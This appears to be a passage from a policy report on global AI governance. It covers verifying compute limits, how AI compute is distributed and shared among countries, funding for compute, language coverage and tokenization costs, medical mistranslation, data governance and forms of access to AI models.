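Some of the demand for these tools now comes from inside the industry. On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures at first and 1,324 a few days later, according to Willison (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

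In an open letter, employees of frontier AI labs warned that AI companies may be close to automating their own research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". The employees therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request.

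Signing required little commitment, since the letter doesn't oblige any company to admit inspectors or declare its chips. Mowshowitz quotes a rough count that about 4% of employees at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed, with a much higher share at Anthropic than at Google. Still, it is unusual for senior people at rival companies to ask for a system that could restrain them all. Experts told Nolan (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026) that no company can credibly slow down alone, and that the companies want a neutral party to verify that everyone follows the same rules.

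On 16 September, Guterres similarly warned that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). In November, he called on governments to establish common safeguards within a year, as Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports. On Ansari's estimates, a pause that began that soon would have to rely on visiting inspectors, electricity meters and billing records. These could confirm that a known data centre had switched off, but would be much less reliable at confirming that it had stopped training new models and was only serving customers, a kind of pause that companies could more easily afford.

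### How well the nuclear comparison holds up

The comparison with nuclear material works best for supply. Uranium enrichment and advanced chipmaking both need rare, expensive equipment, and inspectors can count what each produces. Chipmaking may be easier to watch because so few companies do it.

However, AI has no fixed minimum of compute comparable to the minimum amount of nuclear material that physics sets for a bomb. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take 10²³ in four years, and a container of 100 H100s could train it in 29 days. Developers can also train a large model, keep it private and use its outputs to train a smaller one that stays under the threshold. An agency could keep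 lowering its threshold, but it would then have to monitor many more sites, including those that satellites can't find.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that if governments control only compute, progress continues through better data and algorithms. It therefore considers how to verify limits on research itself. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would monitor where AI researchers work. That is far more intrusive than counting chips, and many governments and scientists would surely oppose it.

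Distributed training is a smaller problem for now. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. One project synchronised its machines only once every 38 minutes, which leaves little traffic for inspectors to notice. But these models are much smaller than frontier models, and it is unclear whether the method can train models as large.

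Training thresholds also don't count the compute a model uses after training. A developer can often get better answers by letting the same model work longer on each problem, or by running many copies at once. Running thousands of copies also takes a lot of chips, which is a good reason to inspect total computing capacity as well as individual training runs. Two of the proposals already include limits on processing speed, equivalent to about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s.

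Commercial secrets are harder to protect in a data centre than in a nuclear plant. An inspector might get close to a trained model that was very expensive to develop and that a thief could copy. Trager and colleagues note that some states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn technological secrets. Most of the methods that would let a company prove its compliance without revealing its model still need research, so for now thorough inspection would require companies to reveal more than most would want to.

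Even with a perfect count of chips, governments would also miss many of the risks they worry about. Inspectors could have verified every chip OpenAI used without learning anything about the Medicare breach. Compute inspection is a good way to enforce limits on the size of AI projects, but governments would still need model tests and incident reports to learn how systems behave.

### Countries with little to inspect

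Most countries have no frontier data centre, so an AI agency would do much of its work in the United States and China, which would also have the most power over it. The IAEA, by contrast, mainly inspects states without nuclear weapons. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and signed the July letter, wrote that these two countries would be enough to start with. A deal between them would be easier to negotiate than a global treaty and would cover most frontier development. But other countries would have to rely on inspections without having helped write the rules, and they might never see the results.

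Certification and peer review raise the opposite worry, that countries with little compute would have to follow rules set by others. The FATF has about 40 members, but more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. A small country could similarly lose access to chips because its regulator failed a test designed for frontier models that the country will never build. Built-in off-switches would be worse, since whoever controlled them could disable a university's or hospital's computers in another country. Ansari considers this mainly a political obstacle, which better engineering can't remove. Testing verification on chip exports is sensible, but it would make importing countries among the first to receive inspectors.

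Trager and colleagues propose an organisation whose board would include states with and without frontier AI, technical experts and civil society. The organisation would also monitor companies on behalf of governments that can't afford a regulator. This would make compliance cheaper, but it wouldn't by itself give those governments more influence. Powerful states may insist on privileges before they join. The IAEA, for example, reserves board seats for the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology.

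Countries with little compute may therefore gain more from specific rights than from a minority of seats. They could demand the right to see the results of every inspection and to request inspections themselves. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can ask for a challenge inspection of another. A similar rule for AI would let Ghana ask for an inspection of a data centre in Virginia.

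## Computing power: who has it and how it could be shared

In most countries, universities, companies and ministries rent computing power from abroad, rely on free allowances or do without. UN officials and several governments want to share it more widely through credits, public pools or a joint laboratory. How much these measures would help depends on where the chips need to be, who can switch them off and how many a realistic budget would buy.

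### Counting the world's AI compute

According to the most often quoted figures, the United States had 75% of the computing power in large AI clusters in March 2025, China had 15% and the rest of the world had 10%. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI used these figures in its July report. They come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which used company announcements, supercomputer rankings and other public records to identify about 500 clusters that had started up since 2019. Each cluster had to stand on a single campus, contain chips suited to training AI models, and have at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading cluster at the time it opened.

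These are the AI supercomputers that researchers could find, so the Panel's executive summary isn't quite right to call them "the world's top 500 AI supercomputers". Pilz and colleagues estimate that these machines hold only 10 to 20% of the world's AI computing capacity. The researchers found about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's. Their search probably covered governments better than companies, because governments publish more about their machines. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

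Pilz and colleagues checked the national shares against other data and consider them sound despite the gaps. The size of the American lead depends on the unit. In 16-bit arithmetic, the measure behind the 75% and 15% shares, the United States has about five times as much compute as China. In H100-equivalents, which express each cluster as a number of Nvidia's H100 chips, it has nearly eight times as much, with 850,000 to China's 110,000. The European Union has 50,000. Measuring in H100-equivalents rates chips higher if they can do faster, less precise arithmetic, which favours newer chips.

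A newer count tracks chips rather than buildings. Companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so customs records show where most of them go. In October 2026 Epoch AI, the research organisation that published *Geopolitics of AI*, used these records and data on Chinese production to estimate that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成*. China has about 18% of the chips by number, but they are slower on average.

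That leaves about 18% for everyone else, compared with 10% in the older count. The difference is not evidence of progress for poor countries, because the two counts measure different things and "everyone else" includes Japan, the Gulf states and all of Europe. Customs records also miss smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, and its middle estimate would be about a third of all the compute in the country.

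Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But these ownership figures don't show who can use the chips, because the five companies rent much of their compute out and most frontier developers don't own the chips they use. A laboratory in Dakar can, in principle, rent computing power from a data centre in Oregon.

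### Where the data centre stands, who owns it and who made the chips

Governments that worry about depending on foreign compute often say they want "compute sovereignty". In *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu split this into three questions: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, which country's companies own it, and which country's companies supplied the chips. They answered each question for nine large US, Chinese and European cloud companies, which together have about 70% of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* and The Decoder report the main results.

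| Level | Result |
|---|---|
| Territory | 132 of 225 cloud regions have AI chips. They are in 33 countries, and 24 of these have chips suited to training |
| Owner | American companies run 87 of the 132 regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies 6 |
| Chipmaker | Only the United States and China have chips from domestic suppliers |

Chip design is the most concentrated of the three levels. American companies design over 95% of the chips, according to Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*. A country can therefore host computing power without owning it or designing the chips. If a government persuades Microsoft to build a data centre outside its capital, an American company still owns the computing power and probably fills the centre with American chips.

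The study is better at showing which countries have no AI compute than how much the others have. It counts a region with a few hundred chips the same as one with a hundred thousand, so the United States has only 26 of the 132 regions (20%) despite having around three quarters of the world's AI compute. The study covers nine companies and leaves out small local providers. Brazil is the only country in South America where any of the nine has AI chips, and South Africa is the only one in Africa. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) used this kind of result to claim that more than 150 countries "have none at all", which goes further than the evidence. Those countries have no AI region run by one of the nine companies, but some have a university cluster or a local provider.

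*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examines the second level more closely, using public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion. American companies operate 18% of the projects, but these account for 48% of the total value, and for 56% of the value of projects meant for AI. Projects operated by companies from the host country account for 11% of the total value. These shares are rough because the researchers could not identify the operator for more than a third of the value, and their search ended in 2024. But they suggest that a lot of spending on national data centres has gone to facilities that foreign companies run.

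### When the location of the chips matters

Distance is usually a small obstacle to sharing computing power. Light in optical fibre covers 10,000 kilometres in about 50 milliseconds, so sending a question from Nairobi to a server in Europe and getting the answer back adds perhaps a tenth of a second. That delay would be a problem for a remote-controlled vehicle, but a person waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer won't notice it. Distance matters even less for training, because no user is waiting. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) makes this point when it argues that companies could train advanced models in the Global South. Researchers in the Global South can likewise train models on chips in Norway.

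Cheap electricity is also a weaker reason to build data centres at home than it seems. In the World Bank working paper *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, Lokshin (2026) modelled the cost of producing computing power in 85 countries. Hardware makes up about 90% of the cost and sells at a world price, so total costs differ by only 12 to 20% between countries. Kyrgyzstan has the lowest modelled cost, but it has only 5 megawatts of data centre capacity and has attracted almost no foreign investment to build more.

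Higher borrowing costs can easily cancel out what a country saves on electricity. If a data centre company in a developing country pays 10 percentage points more for capital than a large American company, each GPU-hour (one GPU running for an hour) costs it about $0.29 more. That is roughly four times the full range of electricity costs across the twenty cheapest countries. Cheap loans would therefore help an African data centre more than cheap hydropower would. Lokshin wrote about exporting compute, but the same calculation applies to a country that builds for its own use.

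A shortage of power or water can still rule out a site. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs needs roughly 130 to 180 megawatts, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), and many national grids could not spare that much. Much smaller clusters can also strain local supplies. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) estimates that a single cluster of 1,024 GPUs in the United Arab Emirates, one of the driest countries in the world, uses 34.3 million litres of water a year. Kenya's cluster does little environmental damage by comparison, but it also provides much less compute.

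Law is a stronger reason to care where data centres are, though a domestic data centre does not always protect data from foreign authorities. Under the 2018 CLOUD Act, American authorities can compel American companies to hand over data wherever they store it. According to *Sovereign Compute*, a newsletter article, Microsoft's French subsidiary told the French Senate under oath in June 2025 that it could not guarantee that data stored in France would be kept from American authorities. A health ministry that wants patient records to stay under its own country's law therefore needs a domestic operator as well as a domestic site. Stanford HAI, a research institute, surveyed the "sovereign" products that Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell to governments. It found that these products increase local control but often shift dependence without ending it.

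The last reason is that a supplier can cut off access. The Panel mentions the "coercive power" of withdrawing compute, and how quickly a withdrawal takes effect depends on which of the three levels is foreign. A cloud company can close an account within hours. A foreign company that runs a local data centre can withdraw its staff and software, but the machines stay in the country and somebody else might get them working again. A foreign chipmaker can refuse to sell replacements, which does damage over years as the old chips fail and become outdated. A country that owns its chips can still depend on foreign suppliers, but it has more time to find another one.

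### Renting or building

The first argument for renting GPUs is that they lose value quickly. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, installing 100,000 GPUs costs $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 each. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, renting one GPU continuously for a year costs $17,520. A buyer who used the chips continuously would break even with renting after about two to three years, excluding electricity and staff costs. If the chips sat idle half the time, breaking even would take about three and a half to six years, and by then they would be well out of date.

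A small country that bought its own GPUs would struggle to keep them busy. It might want 1,000 GPUs for a month to train a language model and very few for the rest of the year. It would also have to compete with American companies to hire engineers who can run a large cluster. Money spent on chips can't be spent on data, teachers or clinics. A country that rents avoids these problems and can move to newer chips when they arrive.

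One objection to relying on rented computing power is that the price leaves out the risk of losing access. Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) describes demand for AI chips as outstripping supply, and in a shortage a cloud company will probably serve its largest customers first. The Panel argues that countries increasingly need compute within their borders for autonomy, leverage and national security. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* argues more narrowly that countries need only enough pooled compute to make their dependence reversible. This argument is more persuasive because it doesn't require any country to match the United States. If a government has no alternative source of compute, foreign AI companies can ignore its rules when compliance matters most.

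Both sides have a point, because the right choice depends largely on what the compute is for. Renting is fine for training and experiments, which can wait a few weeks if a supplier lets a country down. Systems that hospitals or the tax office use every day need a local backup, which a modest cluster can provide at low cost. Brookings (2026) recommends a similar approach called "managed interdependence", in which countries map where they depend on others, use several suppliers and insist on standards that let them switch. It makes little sense for a poor country to build a large national cluster to compete at the frontier. As *Sovereign by necessity?* puts it, a determined state "can always build last year's model", but a model of that standard may already be available for free.

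### Five ways to share compute

| Design | Who pays | Who allocates time, and how | When chips age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud credits | The cloud company, or a donor | The company, on application | The company replaces them |
| National pool (India) | Government and users share the bill | A government programme approves users | Private suppliers replace them, if the contracts keep paying |
| Regional pool (Bridgetown) | Governments, businesses and philanthropies | Undecided | Undecided |
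| Joint laboratory (CERN model) | Member states, by national income | Scientific committees, on merit | Members have to pay again every few years |
| European gigafactories | Mostly private investors, with public money | Owners sell most of the time; public funders decide on their share | Owners replace them if business is good |

Credits are the quickest to arrange because a company can grant free or discounted time on machines that already exist. The Panel lists them among the things that would help local developers. Users also don't have to replace old chips themselves. But the company decides who gets the credits, for how long and on which of its services, and a project built entirely on one company's cloud may have to pay full price when the credits run out. A donor could fix much of this by buying time from several companies under multi-year contracts and letting an independent committee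 allocate it.

India has the best-known public pool of computing power, run under a programme called the IndiaAI Mission. The government owns few of the chips. Private data centre companies bid to supply GPUs, and the government lists these on a portal where students, researchers and start-ups apply to use them. It pays up to 40% of the bill for approved users. By the government's count, the pool had about 38,000 GPUs by the end of 2025, at a subsidised rate of around 65 rupees (less than one US dollar) an hour. The programme has also given a few start-ups large blocks of GPUs to train models for Indian languages.

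This design avoids the worst risk of public ownership, which is being left with old machines and no budget to replace them. But it also lets the government choose winners, and a start-up that it turns down has to pay the market price while competing against subsidised companies. Few other countries could copy the design directly, because India has a large private data centre industry whose companies can bid against each other, and a home market that makes bidding worthwhile. At a panel in New Delhi in February 2026, described in Digital Watch's *Smart Regulation Rightsizing Governance for the AI Revolution* (2026), Rajesh Nambiar of the Indian software association Nasscom offered the pool as a model for developing countries, together with public-private consortia and credits from cloud companies. He also said that compute remains scarce and expensive for developing countries, even after adjusting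 for local purchasing power.

Small countries could get a similar result by working together. Participants at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, in November 2026 proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give every country a basic level of compute through shared regional pools of GPUs, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The ITU had recorded similar ideas a year earlier, including global funds for compute and an "AI commons" that pools resources across borders.

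The main advantage of sharing is that neighbouring countries rarely all need their chips at once. Suppose 15 island states each want 1,000 GPUs for one month a year. If each bought its own, they would need 15,000 in total, but a shared pool of 1,250 would be enough if they spread their use evenly over the year. At $30,000 to $50,000 per GPU, the hardware would cost about $40 million to $60 million instead of $450 million to $750 million. Real demand would be less even, so the pool would need some spare capacity, but the saving would still be very large.

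Nobody at Bridgetown seems to have settled who would get computing time from a shared pool, and this could easily make a pool fail. Equal shares are simple, but give an island of 11,000 people as much as a country of 100 million. Shares by contribution favour the members that need help least. If a committee judges applications on merit, most computing time will go to the few countries with strong computer science departments. A mixed rule would probably work best. It would guarantee every member a minimum, allocate the rest on merit, and return unused time to the pool.

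The members would also have to agree on a host. The chips would be in one country, subject to its laws and reliant on its power grid, and the other members would depend on that country much as they now depend on the United States. In Lokshin's model, distrust between countries acts like a tax on compute that crosses a border, and neighbours do not necessarily trust each other more than they trust Amazon. Two sites in different countries would cost more but would keep the pool running if one host withdrew.

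A laboratory modelled on CERN, the European particle physics centre near Geneva, would go further, because its members would do research together as well as share machines. CERN's member states pay according to national income and have one vote each, and scientific committees choose the experiments. Researchers from non-member countries can take part through their universities. Ho and colleagues suggested in 2023 that an AI version could concentrate on safety research, with enough compute and model access to study the most advanced systems. The Panel writes that developing AI has become so expensive that it "may take coalitions of countries" to pool the compute, data, energy and talent, though it doesn't mention CERN in this context.

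CERN is an attractive precedent for governing a shared AI laboratory but a poor one for equipping it. A particle accelerator stays useful for decades, partly because better ones are not built every year. The performance of leading AI clusters has grown about 2.5 times a year, according to Pilz and colleagues. A laboratory that matched the leader on its opening day would have about a fortieth of the leader's performance four years later. To replace 100,000 GPUs every four years, its members would have to spend $750 million to $1.25 billion a year on chips alone, which is comparable to CERN's total annual spending. A group of rich countries could afford this, but their parliaments would have to keep approving it. Countries would also disagree about who owned an AI model with commercial or military value, a problem CERN has mostly avoided.

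The same objection is weaker for a laboratory that doesn't try to keep up with the frontier. *Sovereign by necessity?* estimates that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months. If that continues, the need falls 64-fold in four years, so an old cluster can train far better models than it could when it was new. It would still be good enough to build a speech recogniser for Wolof, though poorly suited to frontier research. The cost of electricity eventually makes old chips not worth running. The energy efficiency of leading clusters has improved by about a third each year, so a four-year-old cluster uses roughly three times as much electricity as a new one for the same work.

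The European Union's planned AI gigafactories are closer to industrial policy than to sharing. In November 2026 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, said the plan was for seven sites costing about €30 billion in total. That is a little over €4 billion each, enough for about 100,000 GPUs at the prices above. Private investors are to pay most of the cost, while the EU and national governments contribute the rest in return for a share of the computing time. European researchers and start-ups should benefit, provided the public share is large enough and the owners don't keep the newest chips for paying customers. The gigafactories will do little directly for Africa or the Caribbean unless European governments set aside some of their share for outsiders. Five percent of the seven sites' capacity would be about 35,000 GPUs, nearly as many as India's whole pool.

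### What $3 billion would buy

Guterres has set a target of $3 billion for a proposed Global Fund on AI. The fund would have other things to pay for, but spending all of it on compute gives an upper limit. A GPU-year is one GPU running for a year, which has 8,760 hours, so:

GPU-years = budget ÷ (hourly price × 8,760)

At an assumed $2 an hour, $3 billion buys $3 billion ÷ $17,520, or about 171,000 GPU-years.

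Rental prices vary a lot with the type of chip and the length of the contract, so it helps to check the $2 assumption against current hardware costs. If a GPU costs $40,000, the middle of the 2026 range, lasts four years and is busy 80% of the time, the hardware costs $1.43 per hour of use. If that is 90% of the total, as in Lokshin's model, the full cost is about $1.60, or $1.90 for an operator who has to borrow at developing-country rates. A commercial provider would add its profit, which could be large in a shortage. So $2 is a reasonable price for a pool that owns its chips or negotiates well, but a small customer renting the newest chips should expect to pay more.

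The fund would surely not spend everything in one year, so the table spreads the money over five years. It then divides the annual amount equally among the 118 countries that the Advisory Body found were outside the main AI initiatives.

| Price per GPU-hour | GPU-years for $3 billion | GPUs running for five years | GPUs per country |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.60 | 214,000 | 42,800 | 363 |
| $2 | 171,000 | 34,200 | 290 |
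| $3 | 114,000 | 22,800 | 193 |
| $4 | 85,600 | 17,100 | 145 |

In March 2025 the leading AI cluster was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. It had 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion and drew 300 megawatts. At $2 per chip per hour, the whole fund could rent a somewhat smaller cluster for one year. Spread over five years, the money would rent about a sixth as many chips as Colossus had, to be shared among 118 countries. This comparison is also dated. If leading clusters kept doubling in performance every nine months, the largest one in December 2026 would be about five times as powerful as Colossus was in March 2025.

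The fund could not bring these countries close to the frontier, but 290 GPUs would still be useful. If they were H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, they could perform about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations in a year and repeat the training of the open model BLOOM in 58 days. Adapting an existing open model to a local language takes far less computing. The number of GPUs would become a limit once the public started using the models. In a country of 30 million people, 290 GPUs is about one for every 100,000 people, which might be enough for a service that nurses or farm advisers use but not for a general chatbot.

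The fund's share of world capacity would shrink quickly whatever it did. According to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. If that trend continued, a pool that opened with 1% of world capacity and bought no new chips would hold less than 0.03% three years later. This is a good reason for a fund to sign contracts that let it move to newer hardware. It doesn't justify giving up, because the nurses' service would still work.

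Dividing the chips into 118 small clusters would also lose one of the benefits of buying together. If the countries shared all 34,200 GPUs and took turns, each would have the whole pool for about three days a year. The total amount of computing would be the same, but a training run on the scale of BLOOM would take about 12 hours instead of 58 days, if the GPUs were in one place with fast connections between them. Researchers could then correct their mistakes and try again later in the year. Services that people use every day can't run for three days and then stop, so the countries would have to reserve some of the chips for them and take turns on the rest.

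## Data, languages and models: what countries can obtain and what can be withdrawn

GPUs are of little use without a model to run on them and data to adapt it. Most countries get their models from American or Chinese companies, whose training data covers a few languages well and most others hardly at all. A supplier can switch off a paid model service within hours, but nobody can take back a model that users have already downloaded. Similarly, a community that publishes recordings of its language can't recall them once companies have trained on them.

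### Counting the languages that AI could serve

Developers have served the world's more than 7,000 languages very unevenly. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) counts the models on Hugging Face by language. English gained up to 50,000 new models in a year, while the languages at the bottom of the ranking gained about four each. The number of speakers explains only about 30% of the differences. Breton, with some 200,000 speakers, has as many models as Igbo, with 31 million. These counts overstate how well the smaller languages are served, because a model can list a language without working well in it.

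The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also reports a more hopeful figure, that over 1,000 languages already have the foundations they need for inclusion in AI. This comes from an index that Occhini and colleagues built for 6,003 languages, in five steps:

1. They collected 29 features of each language and its speakers. These fall into three groups: AI resources such as web text and translations, digital infrastructure such as internet speed, and social and economic conditions such as literacy.
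2. They rescaled most features to run from 0.01 to 1.
3. They asked 48 experts to rank the features, and used the rankings to set the weights.
4. They combined the features into one score for each group, and the three group scores into one overall score.
5. They reduced the score if a yes-or-no feature was missing, such as a national cybersecurity law.

The fourth step uses a geometric mean, so that a language can't easily make up for a serious weakness:

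readiness = ∛(AI resources × infrastructure × social conditions) × penalties

A language that scored 0.1 for AI resources and 0.8 for each of the others would get 0.4 before penalties, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.57.

Occhini and colleagues conclude that more than a thousand languages, beyond those AI already serves well, have the foundations for language technology. Of these, 597, mostly in Africa and Asia, have fewer than three models or other language tools. The Panel overstates this result in one passage by describing all of the 1,000 or more languages as unserved. Anna Korhonen, who co-wrote the study, is also a member of the Panel.

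The index is a good guide to where investment might produce results quickly, but the total of 1,000 is uncertain. The paper doesn't state the score at which a language counts as ready, and a slightly different cut-off could change the total a lot. Where local data were missing, the researchers used averages from elsewhere in the country or figures from a country at a similar level of development. A small Indigenous language in a rich region could therefore look ready because people nearby have fast internet. Only one expert in each of the two surveys listed an African affiliation. The index measures whether a language technology is feasible, and Occhini and colleagues state that only the speakers can say whether they want it.

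### Why the same question costs more in Amharic

Language models read text as tokens, which are short strings of characters. A tokenizer splits the text using a fixed vocabulary that developers build from sample text. It usually gives common English words one token each, but it breaks words in languages that were rare in the sample into many tokens, sometimes one per byte. Companies charge by the token, so speakers of these languages pay more for the same content. They also wait longer for answers, and the model can process less of their text at once.

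Two studies measured this for the same OpenAI tokenizer. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) compared the total number of tokens in 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) compared tokens per word in a collection of general sentences.

| Language | Tokens for the same text (English = 1) | Tokens per word (English = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 1.42 | 1.54 |
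| Zulu | 1.62 | 2.26 |
| Hausa | 2.15 | 1.35 |
| Yoruba | 3.14 | 1.85 |
| Amharic | 6.76 | 7.36 |

Somide treats the second measure as the extra cost of saying the same thing, but this is correct only if both languages need the same number of words. Zulu words are long and carry a lot of meaning, so counting tokens per word overstates the language's cost. Hausa and Yoruba probably use more and shorter words, so the same count understates theirs. The choice of texts may explain some of the difference, but Câmara's measure is the better guide to a bill.

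Somide estimates that a chat service handling a million long English queries a month on GPT-5 would cost about $183,000 a year. At Câmara's ratios, the same service would cost about $393,000 in Hausa, $574,000 in Yoruba and $1.2 million in Amharic.

Switching models can remove much of this cost. By Somide's figures, Google's open-weight Gemma 4 needs about a third as many tokens as GPT-5 for the same Amharic text. But open-weight models do not always use fewer tokens. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) reports that Bengali took 1.56 times as many tokens as English on GPT-4o but about 4.5 times as many on two open-weight models. A ministry should count the tokens in a sample of its own documents before it signs a contract.

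Developers can also repair a tokenizer after training. In *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, Churchill and Skiena (2026) added tokens to a model's vocabulary so that characters that had each taken several tokens took only one. They tested this on 12 low-resource languages, which have little machine-readable text. A small Llama model often processed the shortened text much as it had the original. Adding tokens requires access to the model's internals, so customers of a paid interface can't do it.

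It is less clear that extra tokens make answers worse. Somide compared tokens per word with GPT-4o's accuracy in 15 African languages and found almost no correlation (0.04). Using Câmara's ratios for the nine languages that appear in both studies also gives a correlation close to zero. Wolof needs relatively few tokens, but GPT-4o averaged only 37% on the tests in Wolof, compared with 59% in Amharic, probably because it was trained on very little Wolof. A better tokenizer won't make up for a shortage of training text. Extra tokens can still lower quality indirectly, for example when a farm-advice service has to cut its reference material to fit the model's input limit.

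### Medical mistranslations in Tigrinya

Between 7 and 9 million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia speak Tigrinya. The Panel reports that machine translation into Tigrinya has rendered "smallpox" as "syphilis", "gonorrhoea" as "diabetes" and, in text telling patients what they had received intravenously, "antibiotics" as "insecticides".

These examples come from *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages*, in which Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues (2025) tested Google Translate on 500 medical sentences in Tigrinya and 500 in Amharic. Half of the sentences came from World Health Organization web pages and half from American hospital discharge notes. Native speakers rated how dangerous each error was, and a doctor who speaks both languages checked their ratings.

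Some errors were bizarre, such as an Amharic translation that changed advice to wean a patient off a medicine into advice to cut off breasts. Others would be harder for a patient to notice. One translation dropped the word "non" from "strict non-weight bearing", which reversed the instruction. Others replaced "pounds" with "kilograms" without converting the number, so a patient who should call a doctor after gaining 5 pounds would wait until they had gained 11 pounds.

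The study doesn't show how often Google Translate makes such errors, because the researchers chose sentences that would produce a wide variety of them. They also tested only one tool, and the best models of late 2026 may do better. Nigatu and colleagues suggest that the errors arose because the system's training data included words such as "mass" in everyday sentences but rarely in medical ones. Rewording the English first, or translating through a related language, did not reduce the danger when the underlying translation was poor. These languages lack medical text, which somebody has to write, translate or collect.

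### Who should hold the data

The Advisory Body proposed a global framework for training data in 2024. Four kinds of arrangement come up repeatedly in discussions of how to share this data.

A data commons is a shared collection that anyone can use under the same rules. It is cheap to run and works well for ordinary text and speech. For example, one collection of Tigrinya health leaflets could improve every translation system trained on it. A commons works badly for patient records, because models can memorise their training text and repeat it.

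In a data trust, trustees control the data and have a duty to act in the interests of the people it came from. They could let a local clinic use recordings for free, charge a large company and refuse an advertiser. Trusts suit sensitive data, but they need lawyers and permanent staff. Deciding who should appoint the trustees can also be hard, especially for a language with 31 million speakers in several countries.

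An exchange lists what data exists and sets common standards for describing the language, dialect, script, consent and permitted uses, without having to hold any data itself. A university in Asmara and a hospital in Mekelle could then combine their Tigrinya medical vocabularies without reformatting everything. An exchange is probably the easiest of the four to organise internationally, but it doesn't help a language that has no data to list.

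The last arrangement is to pay communities for recorded speech. A single payment for each hour is simple, but the recipients gain nothing more if the product succeeds. A share of revenue would be fairer but much harder to calculate, because nobody can reliably trace a model's answer to particular recordings.

The main objection to this sharing is that it can become extraction. Companies with the most compute gain the most from free data, whoever collected it. A company could train on a free collection of Amharic text and then sell the model back to Amharic speakers, who would pay nearly seven times the English price for each answer. A similar concern applies to the readiness index, which counts linguists' archives and communities' own efforts to preserve their languages among the foundations. Many of the people recorded in this work could not have imagined that a company might train a commercial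 model on their voices.

The objection is a good reason to attach conditions but not to withhold data altogether, because that would leave patients with the bad translations. A community could license its data free to local users and charge large companies, or ask those companies for discounted access to the resulting model. It needs to set these terms before it publishes anything, because a trust can end a licence but can't easily remove what a model has already learned.

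### Four ways to get a model

The Panel compares AI models by how much of them is open and how much control outsiders have. The table adds limited release, cost and the risk of withdrawal to that comparison.

| Form of access | Cost to the user | What the user can change | Can the supplier withdraw it? | Who can monitor its use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid interface | A fee per token, with no need for chips | Instructions, and sometimes limited retraining | Yes, within hours | The supplier |
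| Limited release to chosen partners | Set by agreement | Whatever the agreement allows | Yes | The supplier |
| Open weights | Usually free to download, but the user pays for chips and engineers | Behaviour, vocabulary and, with more difficulty, knowledge | No, but it can stop releasing new versions | The user, and to some extent a cloud company that hosts the model |
| Fully open development | As above, plus a share of the work for those who help to build it | Everything, including the training data | No | As above, and outsiders can also inspect how the developers built it |

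A paid interface suits a government that wants the best model today and can tolerate an interruption. Open weights are better for a hospital that can't send patient records abroad or risk losing its system. Fully open development gives countries the most influence, since they can help choose the training data, but the Panel describes it as rare.

Governments often call a model "sovereign" after adapting an open-weight one, but Câmara argues that the label is an overstatement. Fine-tuning, which means further training on a modest amount of local data, mainly changes a model's style and format. The adapted model keeps the original's tokenizer, most of its knowledge and its cultural assumptions. The original licence also still applies, and Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires the names of derived models to begin with "Llama". Câmara founded a company that builds its own language models and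 would benefit if governments agreed with him, but the technical point is sound. A health ministry that fine-tunes a model for Hausa can control where it runs, but still depends on the original developer's choices about how to train it.

Countries can already choose among open-weight models from several parts of the world. The Panel names Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, China's DeepSeek and Qwen, and others from Europe, the United Arab Emirates and Russia. It calls Qwen highly competitive.

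A model that scores well on general benchmarks may still perform poorly in Tigrinya. Still, most public services can manage with an open model that is somewhat behind the best closed one. A bigger concern for countries is that companies might stop releasing open models. Users would keep the models they already had, but those models would fall further behind each month.

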